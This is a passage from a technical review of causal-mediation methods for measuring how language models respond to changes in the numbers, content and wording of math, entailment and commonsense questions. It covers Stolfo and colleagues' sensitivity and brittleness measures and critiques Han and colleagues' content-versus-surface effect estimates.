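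They then judge the operation's influence by comparing the total effect of the template with the direct effect of the wording. If a new story with the same operation changes 60% of a model's answers and a new story with a new operation changes 62%, the operation appears to matter little. If the rates are 15% and 90%, the model must be responding to something that only the second kind of edit changes, probably the operation. This comparison gives only a qualitative sense of the operation's influence, and it assumes that the stories differ about equally in both cases.

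### Sensitivity and brittleness

Stolfo and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a model's response to changes in the true result, and "brittleness" for its response to changes that don't affect the true result. A model with low brittleness is robust. The total effect indicates sensitivity and the direct effect indicates brittleness, so a good model has a high total effect and a low direct effect.

Three imaginary models show why we need both numbers. With the share of changed answers as the measure, they would score as follows:

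| Model | Total effect | Direct effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers correctly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers "20" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks a random number each time | almost 1 | almost 1 | about 0 |

The model that always answers "20" is perfectly robust but useless. The random one looks highly sensitive, because its answer nearly always changes when the true result does. A gap near zero between the two effects means that a model responds in much the same way to edits that change the true result and edits that don't. Both models have such a gap, so it can be used to detect either failure but not to distinguish between them.

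### Two ways to measure a change

The study uses two versions of δ. The simpler one, change of prediction, gives the change rate, taking the model's most probable number as its answer. Any change counts in full, whether or not either answer is correct. For example, it counts if the model's answer moves from "20" to "30" when Mark's total rises from 25 to 43.

The other measure, relative change in confidence, considers only the probabilities of the correct answers. Let g be the true result before the edit and g′ the true result after it. The measure is the average of two ratios:

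½ × [(P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′)]

Suppose the edit lowers the probability of "25" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of "43" from 0.05 to 0.5. The ratios are 0.5/0.1 = 5 and 0.45/0.05 = 9, and their average is 7. (These probabilities, like the others in this part, are invented.)

If the true result stays the same, then g = g′ and the measure simplifies to (p − p′)² / (2pp′), where p and p′ are the probabilities of the correct answer before and after the edit. The measure is zero only when p = p′, and it grows whether the model becomes more or less confident in that answer.

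The two measures can disagree in either direction:

- An edit that keeps the sum at 25 lowers the probability of "25" from 0.9 to 0.3, but no other number is more probable. The relative change is 0.67, and the prediction does not change.
- A similar edit lowers the probability of "25" from 0.32 to 0.30, and "24" edges ahead of it with 0.31. The relative change is only about 0.002, but the prediction changes.
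- An edit that moves the sum from 25 to 43 lowers the probability of "25" from 0.01 to 0.001 and raises that of "43" from 0.001 to 0.01. The relative change is 9, yet the model may answer "20" both times.

As the last case shows, a model can have a large total effect in confidence while getting every answer wrong. The ratios also become very large when their denominators are near zero, so a few problems can dominate an average.

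### The problems and the models

The templates came from three public collections, ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP. Patel and colleagues had built SVAMP by varying existing problems. Stolfo and colleagues kept the problems whose question began with "How many" and used a program to turn each question into an unfinished statement, checking a sample by hand. Mark's problem, for instance, ends with "the number of trees that he will have is", and the model has to supply the number as the next token, so it can't write out any working. The final set had 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three.

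All operands and results were whole numbers from 1 to 300, which most of the models represent as single tokens. For each kind of edit, the standard design used 500 pairs of problems per template, or 218,500 pairs for the two-operand templates. The largest models, GPT-3, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA, were too expensive to test at that scale, so they were tested on 20 examples per template, or 8,740 in total.

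The main comparison covers thirteen models. Five are versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. Four come from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-J, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and two sizes of GPT-Neo. The last four are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, called Instruct, Curie, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. Stolfo and colleagues later added Alpaca and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training the smallest of these LLaMA models on instructions.

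The confidence figures for GPT-3 are approximate because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the most likely tokens, at most 100 in the main experiments. When an edit changed the result and the correct answer was missing from this list, the researchers used the lowest listed probability instead, which tends to understate the total effect. When an edit left the result unchanged, they discarded pairs with a missing probability.

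### Results for two-operand problems

The measures gave different results for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The total effect of the operands on confidence was about 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J and about 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX, so by this measure they were much more sensitive than smaller models. But the total and direct effects on predictions were close for both models, because their answers changed almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. A likely explanation is that new numbers shifted probability towards the new correct answer, but often too little to make it the most probable one.

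Davinci-003 did far better. The gap between the total and direct effects of its operands, measured in changed predictions, was 84%. Its direct effect was 0.17, so the total effect must have been close to 1, the maximum. Its answer changed almost every time the true result did, but also in about one in six cases where the result stayed the same. For wording, the gap was 76%. Newer models have little difficulty with problems this short. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026), three open models correctly answered 97% to 99% of MAWPS problems with changed numbers.

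The Davinci models also had the highest direct effects on confidence, even though their direct effects on predictions were low. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these models kept giving the same answer to problems with the same result, while the probability they assigned to that answer varied a great deal.

The smallest versions of GPT-2 rarely changed their answers after any edit. For one of them, the researchers plotted the probability of the correct sum for every pair of numbers from 0 to 50. The probabilities were low overall but noticeably higher where the sum was 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. The model apparently favoured round numbers regardless of the operands, which makes it look stable, like the imaginary model that always answers "20". GPT-J gave the correct sums more probability but was less consistent across pairs with the same sum. Models of intermediate size, from the medium GPT-2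 to GPT-Neo, responded more strongly to every kind of edit, and to a similar degree whether or not the edit changed the result.

In all the models without instruction training, the irrelevant wording had a smaller direct effect than the operands. Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, by contrast, were affected more by a new story than by new numbers with the same result. The two edits are hard to compare in size because one replaces two numbers and the other replaces nearly every word. Current leading models are also less sensitive to rewording. When Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded high-school problems in *MathRobust-LV*, GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

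Stolfo and colleagues compared these effects with accuracy, which they measured as whether the correct number was among the model's ten most probable. Across templates, accuracy correlated with the total effects of the operands (0.24) and the template (0.49), and with the direct effects of the operands (−0.26) and the wording (−0.36). All four correlations have the expected sign but are modest, so the effects can't replace accuracy and don't simply duplicate it.

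Stolfo and colleagues also repeated Patel and colleagues' test, deleting the question from each problem. The total and direct effects then became about equal, as they would for a model that was guessing. The researchers conclude that memorized patterns in the stories had not produced the gaps between the two effects.

### Three operands

The researchers tested only the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 on three-operand problems, because only those did well enough with two operands. With three operands, the gap between total and direct effects shrank sharply. For Davinci-003, the direct effect of the operands rose from 0.17 to 0.87, so the model changed its answer in 87% of cases where the operands changed but the correct result did not. A total effect cannot exceed 1, so the gap was at most 13 percentage points, down from 84.

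Stolfo and colleagues describe this as an increase in brittleness, but the model may not have relied more on familiar numbers. Suppose a model tries to calculate 14 + 9 + 22 and 17 + 11 + 17, which both equal 45, and makes a different small error each time. Its answer changes, so the pair adds to the direct effect just as it would if the model had reacted to the number 17. The direct effect of the operands therefore includes ordinary miscalculation, which is more likely when a model has to do two operations without writing anything down.

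### Size or training

A shorter workshop version of the study, also from 2022, covered eleven models and only two-operand problems. The largest GPT-3 model had a gap of 63% for operands, much larger than that of any smaller model. The researchers saw this as support for the hypothesis that some abilities emerge only in very large models, but noted that they had tested no models between 6 and 175 billion parameters.

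The version published in 2023 at the ACL conference on computational linguistics added models in part of this range, and its results were harder to explain by size alone. The Davinci models performed differently from one another although they were the same size, which points to their training. The LLaMA results support both size and training as explanations. LLaMA's gap grew with size, but its 7-billion-parameter version had a gap of 9.0% for operands, while GPT-NeoX, with nearly three times as many parameters, had a gap of only 5.2%.

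Alpaca's gap was 9.5%, barely above the 9.0% of LLaMA, the model it was made from. Both of its effects were smaller than LLaMA's, so the extra training made the model less brittle but also less sensitive, which the gap alone does not show. Alpaca was trained on instructions for tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, and Stolfo and colleagues suggest that training aimed at reasoning might help more. They could not say which part of Davinci-003's training mattered, because OpenAI had not published the details.

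The workshop version also reported that GPT-J's total effect on confidence was 12 times its direct effect, while the later version reported 30 times. Such a large difference for one model is a reason to treat these ratios as rough.

### Limits of the test

The framework assumes that the problems were not in the models' training data, but the collections were public, and Stolfo and colleagues could not rule out that the models had been trained on them. New numbers make it less likely that a model was trained on the exact problem. The stories may still have been in the training data, and a model may do better on a familiar story than on a new one. The test with deleted questions addresses only part of this concern, since it shows only that the story alone was not enough to produce the effects.

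The limit of 300 excludes larger numbers, fractions and negative results. It also affects the operations unequally. A sum of 25 has 24 possible ordered pairs of operands, and a quotient of 3 has 100, from 3 ÷ 1 to 300 ÷ 100. A product of 17 has only two, 1 × 17 and 17 × 1, so swapping the numbers is the only edit that preserves the result. The wording edits are also limited to the stories in the collections, all of which are in English.

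### Looking inside GPT-J

That study observed only inputs and outputs. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used the same contrast to look for the correct result inside GPT-J. They applied activation patching to pairs of sums, one component at a time, and measured how much the probabilities of the two results changed. The two sums had different results in some pairs and the same result in others, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18.

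A component that carries information about the operands should have an effect in both kinds of pair, while one that carries the result should have much less effect when the results are equal. The early layers at the operand positions had an effect in both kinds, as did the attention components, which move information from one position in the text to another. Components around layers 19 and 20, at the last token before the answer, had a large effect when the result changed and a far smaller one when it did not. GPT-J therefore seems to combine the operands at the end of the question and compute something close to the true result there, even though the earlier study had found that its final answers changed almost as much when the true result stayed the same as when it changed.

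## Estimating content and surface effects by editing questions

Stolfo and colleagues could change the numbers in a problem and keep the correct result, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum. Most questions have no such convenient structure. A question about everyday life has no operands to replace, and its wording and meaning are hard to pull apart. Han and colleagues therefore designed a method that needs only a model's answers and some way of editing the text. They applied it to five collections of questions:

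- 2-Digit Multiplication, with questions such as "What is 50 times 20?"
- GSM8K, school math problems that take several steps
- Word Unscrambling, where the model has to find the English word behind letters such as "hte"
- Analytic Entailment, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another
- CommonsenseQA, multiple-choice questions about daily life

The method produces two edited versions of each question. A content edit changes the task and unavoidably some of the wording, while a surface edit should change only the wording. Researchers rerun the model on both versions and compare how often each edit changes its answer.

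### Two mediators

In the causal graph for this method, arrows run from the question to its content and its surface, and from each of these to the model's answer. Content and surface are therefore both mediators, which makes this a parallel multiple mediator model. No arrow runs directly from the question to the answer, so strictly speaking the question's entire effect on the answer is indirect. Han and colleagues nonetheless call the effect through content "direct" and the effect through surface "indirect", which lets them use the formulas for a single mediator, with surface as the mediator.

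A large direct effect is a good sign here because the direct effect is the wanted influence, whereas in the study of word problems it was the unwanted one.

### The missing counterfactual

To split the total effect of a content edit exactly into a total direct effect and a pure indirect effect, we would need Y(0, M(1)), the answer to a question with the original content but the wording of the edited question.

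No question can have the wording produced by a content edit and still ask for the original content. Suppose the edit hides the first number, so that "What is 50 times 20?" becomes "What is [mask] times 20?" The mask replaces the 50, so a question with exactly this wording can't also ask for 50 times 20. Rewriting the whole question instead of masking a word makes the conflict less obvious but doesn't remove it, because some of the new words carry the new content.

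Other research on the causal effects of text faces the same obstacle. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) say that a core challenge is the need to approximate all the language outside the feature of interest. For researchers who work with existing texts, the problem is a failure of positivity, the requirement that all the necessary combinations occur. A text determines its own properties, so a polite complaint and a rude one cannot have exactly the same words. As *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) explains, once we take the whole text into account, the probability that it has a given property is either 0 or 1.

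Ignoring the rest of the text creates another problem, because any other difference between the polite and rude complaints would then count as an effect of politeness. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes both problems and states that they would be avoided if the edits were so precise that everything except the target property had the same distribution in both groups of texts. Han and colleagues' method depends on a similar condition.

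### The substitute and its formulas

In place of the missing question, Han and colleagues use the surface edit, which should keep the original content and come as close as possible to the wording of the content edit. They also replace subtraction of outputs with a count of changed answers, since we can't subtract "literacy" from "money". The formulas are:

TE = share of questions for which Y(content edit) ≠ Y(original)

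AICE = share of questions for which Y(surface edit) ≠ Y(original)

ADCE = TE − AICE

The approximated indirect causal effect (AICE) estimates the effect of a question's surface on the answer, and the approximated direct causal effect (ADCE) estimates the effect of its content. ADCE ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if every content edit changes the answer and no surface edit does, and it is negative if surface edits change more answers than content edits do.

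Because ADCE is calculated by subtracting AICE, any error in AICE shifts ADCE by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose content edits change 90% of a model's answers, and the change in wording alone would have changed 30%. ADCE should then be 60%. If the surface edits alter the wording less than the content edits do, and change only 10% of answers, ADCE is 80%, and the extra 20 points are an effect of wording counted as an effect of content.

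This dependence is hard to see in the paper's notation. The treatment variable T is 1 for a content edit and 0 for a surface edit, so it doesn't cover the unedited question, which is a third state. Subtracting AICE from TE cancels the output for the unedited question and leaves the average result under T = 1 minus the average under T = 0. By the usual definition, that difference is the total effect of T. An appendix to the paper equates ADCE with the total direct effect, but the two are equal only if the wording of both edits affects the answer equally.

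ADCE is also not the rate at which the two edited versions receive different answers. Each question falls into one of four groups:

| Content edit changes the answer | Surface edit changes the answer | Contribution to ADCE | Do the edited versions get different answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | +1 | yes |
| no | yes | −1 | yes |
| yes | yes | 0 | possibly |
| no | no | 0 | no |

If a model answers "1000" to the original question, "900" after the surface edit and "500" after the content edit, the question belongs in the third row. It adds nothing to ADCE, even though the model gives different answers to the two edited versions. If content edits change 90% of answers and surface edits change 30%, ADCE is 60%, but the model could give different answers to the two edited versions on 60% to 100% of questions.

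### The procedure

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the model on all the questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Make a content edit of each remaining question.
3. Make a surface edit that stays close to the content edit.
4. Run the model on both edited versions.
5. Calculate the two change rates and subtract.

Han and colleagues make one pair of edits for each question in Word Unscrambling and two pairs for each question in the other four collections. A model that gets half of GSM8K's 1,319 questions right is therefore tested on about 2,640 edited questions. Analytic Entailment has only 70 questions, so a model with the same success rate is tested on 140 edited versions of 35 originals. Seventy of those versions are content edits, and one changed answer among them moves the total effect by 1.4 percentage points.

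Only questions that the model first answered correctly are kept, so if a surface edit preserves the correct answer, any change of answer is a mistake. AICE is then the model's error rate on reworded versions of these questions. The total effect, however, does not measure whether the new answers are correct, so a model that responded to every content edit with nonsense would have a total effect of 1.

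The first step also means that each model is tested on different questions, made from the ones it could already answer. As a baseline, Han and colleagues use a copy of Llama-3-70B with random weights, which outputs unrelated word fragments and gets nothing right. That leaves no questions to edit, so the ADCE of zero they report for it is a convention and doesn't test the method.

Mahale recommends rerunning the unedited question to measure chance variation, but the algorithm does not do this. If a model guesses some answers, its correct guesses pass the first step, and many would change on a second run even without an edit. Such changes raise both TE and AICE. They cancel in ADCE only if they are equally common after both kinds of edit.

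### Masking words

For multiplication, GSM8K and Word Unscrambling, where particular words carry the content, Han and colleagues edit a question by replacing one word with a mask. For the content edit, they mask a content word. For the surface edit, they mask the nearest non-content word in the original question.

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What is 50 times 20? | 1000 |
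| Content edit | What is [mask] times 20? | none |
| Surface edit | What [mask] 50 times 20? | 1000 |

Suppose a model answers "1000", then responds that the masked question lacks a number, then answers "1000" again. It scores 1 for TE and 0 for AICE, so the question contributes 1 to ADCE. If it still answers "1000" when the 50 is hidden, the question contributes 0, and the model may have recalled a familiar product from the remaining words.

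This content edit tests whether the model stops giving the old answer when a number it needs is missing. Changing the question to "How much is 10 multiplied by 50?" would test whether the model can work out a new product. The surface edits also vary in severity. Han and colleagues give another example, "What is 50 times 20[mask]", in which the mask replaces only the question mark. Masking a question mark probably affects the answer less than masking a verb, so AICE depends partly on which words are near the content.

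Every question in Word Unscrambling has the same form as "The word hte is a scrambled version of the English word". The content edit masks "hte", and the surface edit masks "word" or "is".

GSM8K questions have no fixed form, so the researchers wrote a list of content words. It contains all digits, the number words from "zero" to "twenty", the tens up to "ninety", and "hundred", "thousand", "million" and "billion". It also contains "times", "minus", "plus", "divided", "multiplied", "dozen" and "twice". The method treats every other word as surface.

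"Half" is missing, although the same paper names it as a content word in its example of a robe that needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber. "More", "fewer", "percent" and "each" are also missing. The omission does no harm in the robe problem, because the words next to "2" are "takes" and "bolts", so the surface edit leaves "half" alone, but it can do harm in other problems. In a GSM8K problem that Han and colleagues print, Kyle pays $19.50 for a book with a 25% discount, and the model must find the original price. The words next to "25%" are "a" and "discount". If the surface edit masks "discount", the hidden word could be "markup", and the answer could be $15.60 instead of $26. A change of answer would then count as sensitivity to wording, although the edit had removed part of the content.

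The list can also produce the opposite error. If a word problem begins "One day", masking "One" would count as a content edit but wouldn't affect the answer. The first error tends to raise AICE, and the second lowers TE. Both make ADCE smaller, so faults in the list are more likely to understate the influence of content than to exaggerate it.

### Rewriting questions

CommonsenseQA and Analytic Entailment have no obvious content words to mask. For these collections, Han and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, rewrite the questions. One set of versions looks like this:

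| Version | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reading newspaper one of many ways to practice your what? | literacy |
| Content edit | Using newspapers to wrap gifts is one way to practice your what? | money |
| Surface edit | Using newspapers to read articles is one way to practice your what? | literacy |

Any answer to the second question except "literacy" counts as a change, so the oddness of "money" as an answer doesn't affect the score. The two edited versions are identical except that one has "wrap gifts" where the other has "read articles", so the surface edit approximates the missing counterfactual.

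For a content edit, Claude receives the question, the answer options and the correct answer, along with instructions to rephrase the question and then modify it so that a different option becomes correct. In response to a separate prompt, Claude then answers the new question. If this answer differs from the original one, the program accepts the edit. Otherwise, the program adds the failed version and a request for another attempt to the conversation, for up to ten rounds.

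The surface edit starts from the accepted content edit. Claude has to change the keywords, altering as few words as possible, so that the original answer fits best again. The program accepts the result if Claude chooses the original answer when it answers the question it has edited.

The paper prints one feedback message for both kinds of edit, which tells Claude that the answer to the modified question differs from the original. This is correct for a failed surface edit, but a content edit fails when the answer hasn't changed. The mistake may waste attempts, but the program still accepts only edits that pass the check.

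Making the surface edit from the content edit can help because both texts then share any unintended changes made in the first edit. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this advantage deliberately to measure how much features such as sentiment affect the scores that reward models give to language models' responses. The paper found that a language model told to change only the sentiment of a text also changes other things. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling. To avoid this, RATE rewrites the text a second time, back to the original sentiment, and compares the two rewrites, both of which have corrected spelling.

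The newspaper question shows the same benefit. The original lacks a verb, and both edited versions supply one. The unedited question drops out of ADCE, so the effect of the improved grammar cancels, at least roughly. Reber and colleagues prove that such side effects cancel on average if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their influence on the score simply adds to that of the target feature. The first condition is doubtful for Han and colleagues, who ask Claude for a free rephrasing in one direction and minimal changes in the other. AICE, by contrast, compares the surface edit with the unedited question, so it includes the effect of everything Claude tidied up.

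### Surface edits that change the meaning

The instruction for a surface edit asks Claude to preserve the answer, and nothing in it asks Claude to preserve the meaning. The examples that Han and colleagues print show the consequences:

| Original | Surface edit | Answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| Where is a doormat likely to be in front of? | Where is a doormat most likely to be placed in front of? | front door |
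| What do people aim to do at work? | What do people primarily aim to do during overtime hours? | complete job |
| Sarah has a pet. So Sarah has a dog. | Sarah has a dog. Sarah has a car. | no entailment |
| Richard yelled at Ethan. Therefore Richard yelled. | Richard yelled at Ethan. Therefore, Ethan was yelled at. | entailment |
| The tabletop is square. So, the tabletop is rectangular. | The tabletop is square and large. So, the tabletop is large. | entailment |

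The doormat edit is good because it keeps the meaning and differs from its content edit in a single word, "most" instead of "least". The overtime edit asks about a different situation. A model that changed its answer might be responding sensibly to the word "overtime", but the method would count this as sensitivity to wording. Of the five CommonsenseQA questions in the paper's main set of examples, this is the only one whose surface edit clearly asks something else.

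The entailment edits are worse, because at least three of the five examples replace the inference with a different one. For example, inferring that a square tabletop is rectangular requires the meanings of the two words, but the conclusion that a square and large tabletop is large only repeats part of the premise. The question about Sarah's dog and car shares almost nothing with the original except the label "no entailment".

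Since this task has only two possible answers, an entirely new question with the same label can pass Claude's check. Another example in the paper reverses the conclusion. The original infers from "Lina met two nurses" that she met at least one woman, which doesn't follow, because both nurses may be men. In the edited version, which is meant to change only the surface, Lina meets two female nurses, and the conclusion is that she did *not* meet at least one woman, which contradicts the premise. Both versions have the label "no entailment", but they differ in meaning as well as wording.

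For entailment, AICE is often the error rate on a different question with the same answer. A new question that is harder than the original makes AICE too high and ADCE too low, and an easier one, as in the tabletop example, does the reverse. The direction of these errors is unpredictable, unlike that of the errors caused by gaps in the GSM8K word list.

### A model that checks its own rewrites

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also one of the twelve models that Han and colleagues test. The program uses Claude's own answers to choose which edits enter the test, and the rule for accepting an edit is almost the same as the rule for scoring it. The program accepts a content edit only if Claude abandons the original answer, which counts towards TE, and a surface edit only if Claude gives the original answer, which keeps AICE low. The prompt for this check opens with the same instructions as the prompt that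 tests models on CommonsenseQA. If Claude answers each accepted edit the same way again, its ADCE on the rewritten questions is 1 by construction. Only chance variation, small differences between the prompts or edits that never passed the check could lower it.

Claude's mistakes also affect the estimates for the other models. If Claude wrongly treats a rewrite as changing the correct answer, a model that correctly keeps the old answer appears insensitive to content.

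Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, studied how to choose a judge for this kind of check. Five open models rewrote news items, film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the correct label would change. Fifteen judge models, including those five, then labelled the results, as did 90 people. Judges from a different model family with no special training on the task agreed best with people. Even the best judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of rewrites it found had changed the label. For the pairs of sentences, which resemble Analytic Entailment, people found that every rewrite had changed the label, while the judges missed many of the changes. For film reviews, the judges usually saw more changes than people did. The study did not include Claude, so the size of the error may not carry over, but the finding is a reason to have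 people check at least a sample of the edits.

A model may also do better on text that it wrote itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English, and an independent program scored the translations. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other two models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. *Silencer* (2025) likewise reports that models favour themselves when they generate test questions, and finds several causes.

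Xu and colleagues attribute much of the bias to the repetitive style of models in languages they handle poorly, and consider it minimal in languages with plenty of training data. The questions in CommonsenseQA and Analytic Entailment are in English, so Claude's style probably gives it little advantage there. The acceptance rule is a more serious problem because it favours Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any language.

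### The case for the assumptions

Han and colleagues argue that their method satisfies the three standard assumptions of mediation analysis: positivity, consistency and sequential ignorability.

For positivity, they say that any content can occur with every wording "consistent with" it. This is true, since we can ask for 50 times 20 in many ways. But the indirect effect needs the original content with the wording of a different question, which may not be consistent with that content. For example, "What is [mask] times 20?" is not among the wordings they permit for 50 times 20. Their argument therefore establishes positivity only for the combinations they can write, which don't include the counterfactual that the indirect effect needs.

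The paper derives consistency from the claim that its graph contains every relevant variable. That claim rules out hidden causes, but consistency requires an observed result to match the potential outcome it stands for. The label "surface edit" also covers many changes. For example, masking "is" and masking the question mark both count as T = 0, but a model may respond differently to each. AICE therefore averages over the particular edits tested, and another equally reasonable set could give a different value.

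The assumption of sequential ignorability rules out hidden common causes. It is easier to justify here than in a medical study, because the experimenters make the edits themselves and every question receives both kinds. Han and colleagues add that content and surface are independent given the question. In a sense this must be true, since the full text of a question determines both. But that doesn't mean an editor can change one without changing the other, and they say that changing the content inevitably changes the surface.

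So the main threat to the method is that an edit may not make the change it is labelled as making, and none of the three arguments addresses this. Confounding of the kind epidemiologists face is a lesser concern.

### A check with known effects

Nobody knows the true content effect for a real language model, so Han and colleagues also tested their formulas on artificial data. In the simulation, the question, its content and its surface are single numbers. The question x is a random number, and the content d and the surface s are each equal to x plus a little noise. The outcome y is 1 if

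c₁d + c₂s + noise > 0

and 0 otherwise. The weights c₁ and c₂ determine how much the outcome depends on content and on surface. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, on 100,000 such cases. They defined the true effect of content as the average change in the model's output when d alone rises by one unit, and the true effect of surface in the same way.

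They then imitated the editing procedure on 10,000 new cases. For TE, they set d to 0 and added a small random amount to s. For AICE, they added the same amount to s and left d alone. They calculated ADCE as the difference between TE and AICE.

As c₁ rose from 0 to 1, the true effect of content grew and the true effect of surface shrank. ADCE and AICE followed these trends, and the gap between them followed the true gap. The true effects ranged from 0 to 0.25, and the estimates matched them closely only after the researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. The mismatch in size is not surprising, because the response to a one-unit increase and the response to setting d to 0 are different quantities. But rescaling makes agreement easier, because two rising curves stretched to fill the same range must meet at both ends and can differ only in between.

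The larger weakness is that TE and AICE use the same altered value of s. In the simulation, the surface edit therefore has exactly the same wording as the content edit, and the experimenter can set the content to 0 without changing the surface. Because the simulation includes the missing counterfactual, the check shows that the subtraction works when the edits are perfect. A harder test would change s more in the content edit than in the surface edit, as may happen when Claude rewrites a question, and measure how far ADCE moves from the true effect.

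## Results for arithmetic, entailment and commonsense questions

Before measuring content and surface effects on a large scale, Han and colleagues ran a small trial on two-digit multiplication with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and masked one word in each question. With a surface word hidden, the models still answered 81% and 89% of the questions correctly. With a number or the word "times" hidden, those figures fell to 53% and 6%. A question with a hidden number has no correct answer, so the last two figures presumably count responses that repeated the original product. Some repetition is expected because a model given "What is 50 [mask] 20?" may fill in "times".

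The main study covers twelve models from 2023 and 2024. The eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, are three sizes of Llama 2, the two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and Mixtral-8x22b. The four closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The baseline is the copy of Llama-3-70b with random weights.

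### Content effects rise with accuracy

Most of the models had a positive ADCE, which means that content edits changed their answers more often than surface edits did. Within each family of open models, the larger versions had both higher accuracy and higher ADCE. Han and colleagues then plotted ADCE against accuracy for each task and fitted a straight line. For multiplication, the line is

ADCE = 0.54 × accuracy + 0.43

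For each task, the table gives the slope of the fitted line and R², the share of the variation in ADCE that the line accounts for. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted equations.

| Task | Questions | Kind of edit | Slope | R² | ADCE on the line at 50% accuracy | ADCE on the line at 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Digit Multiplication | 1,000 | masking | 0.54 | 0.859 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
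| GSM8K | 1,319 | masking | 0.81 | 0.784 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Word Unscrambling | 1,000 | masking | 0.60 | 0.846 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Analytic Entailment | 70 | rewriting | 1.64 | 0.862 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | rewriting | 0.93 | 0.977 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

If one model's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the lines predict an ADCE about 0.05 higher on multiplication and about 0.16 higher on entailment. The entailment line can't hold up to perfect accuracy, because it would put ADCE above its maximum of 1.

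Han and colleagues interpret the slope as the extra understanding of content that a task requires for each gain in accuracy. They attribute the low slopes of multiplication and unscrambling to the tasks' fixed format and reliance on a single skill. They attribute the steeper slopes of the other three tasks to their complexity, which comes from several steps of reasoning, varied logical relationships or broad knowledge.

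The lines don't establish this, because they compare different models at one time and so can't show what any one model would need to improve. Four of the five lines also reach an ADCE of about 1 at perfect accuracy, so for those tasks the slope mainly reflects how high the line starts. Multiplication has a shallow slope because even models with middling accuracy have a high ADCE. At 50% accuracy its line is at 0.70, compared with 0.21 for entailment. So by the study's own measure, a model with middling accuracy depends more on content in multiplication than in entailment.

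The way the questions were edited could produce the same pattern. The two tasks with rewritten questions have the steepest slopes, and the three with masked questions have the shallowest. With five tasks, this would happen by chance one time in ten. Masking deletes information, so even a weak model will often stop giving its old answer. A rewritten question is complete and still has the old answer among its options, so a weak model can easily choose it again. This would lower the ADCE of weak models on the rewritten tasks and make those lines steeper, regardless of the task's complexity.

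The tasks also differ in answer format. Each entailment question has only two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about half the questions right. If ADCE rises from 0 to 1 while accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, the slope of ADCE against accuracy is 2.

In Word Unscrambling, the content edit hides all the scrambled letters, and nothing else in the question indicates the answer. A model could repeat its original answer only by luck, perhaps by guessing a common word such as "the". The total effect should therefore be close to 1 for every model, and ADCE close to 1 − AICE. Differences in ADCE between models on this task would then mostly reflect how they respond to surface edits, such as masking "word" or "is".

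With only twelve models, the slopes are also uncertain. If we treat the models as independent, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.69 for multiplication, 0.51 to 1.11 for GSM8K and 0.83 to 1.03 for CommonsenseQA. GSM8K, which Han and colleagues place among the steep tasks, could belong with either group. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family share much of their design and training. For entailment, each accuracy figure is also based on only 70 questions, so it is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points in either direction.

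The link between accuracy and ADCE appears in all five tasks and under both kinds of edit, so it is better supported than the explanation of the slopes.

### Open and closed models

Han and colleagues compared the two components by subtracting AICE from ADCE for each model and task. They report that the closed models relied mainly on content, while the open models, Llama 2 in particular, were more sensitive to surface. This sensitivity decreased as the open models grew larger. The chart of these results has no printed values, so it shows the direction of the differences but not their exact size.

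The subtraction sets a demanding standard. Because ADCE is itself the total effect minus AICE,

ADCE − AICE = TE − 2 × AICE

The difference is positive only if content edits change more than twice as many answers as surface edits do. Suppose content edits change 90% of a model's answers and surface edits change 50%. ADCE is then 0.40 and the difference is −0.10. This puts the model on the "surface" side of the chart, even though content edits change its answers more often.

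A separate test on multiplication suggests that surface edits other than masking also affect models' answers. Han and colleagues tested five Llama models on questions edited in four ways: masking a word, replacing it with an asterisk, swapping words and rephrasing the question. After every kind of edit, the models failed some questions that they had first answered correctly.

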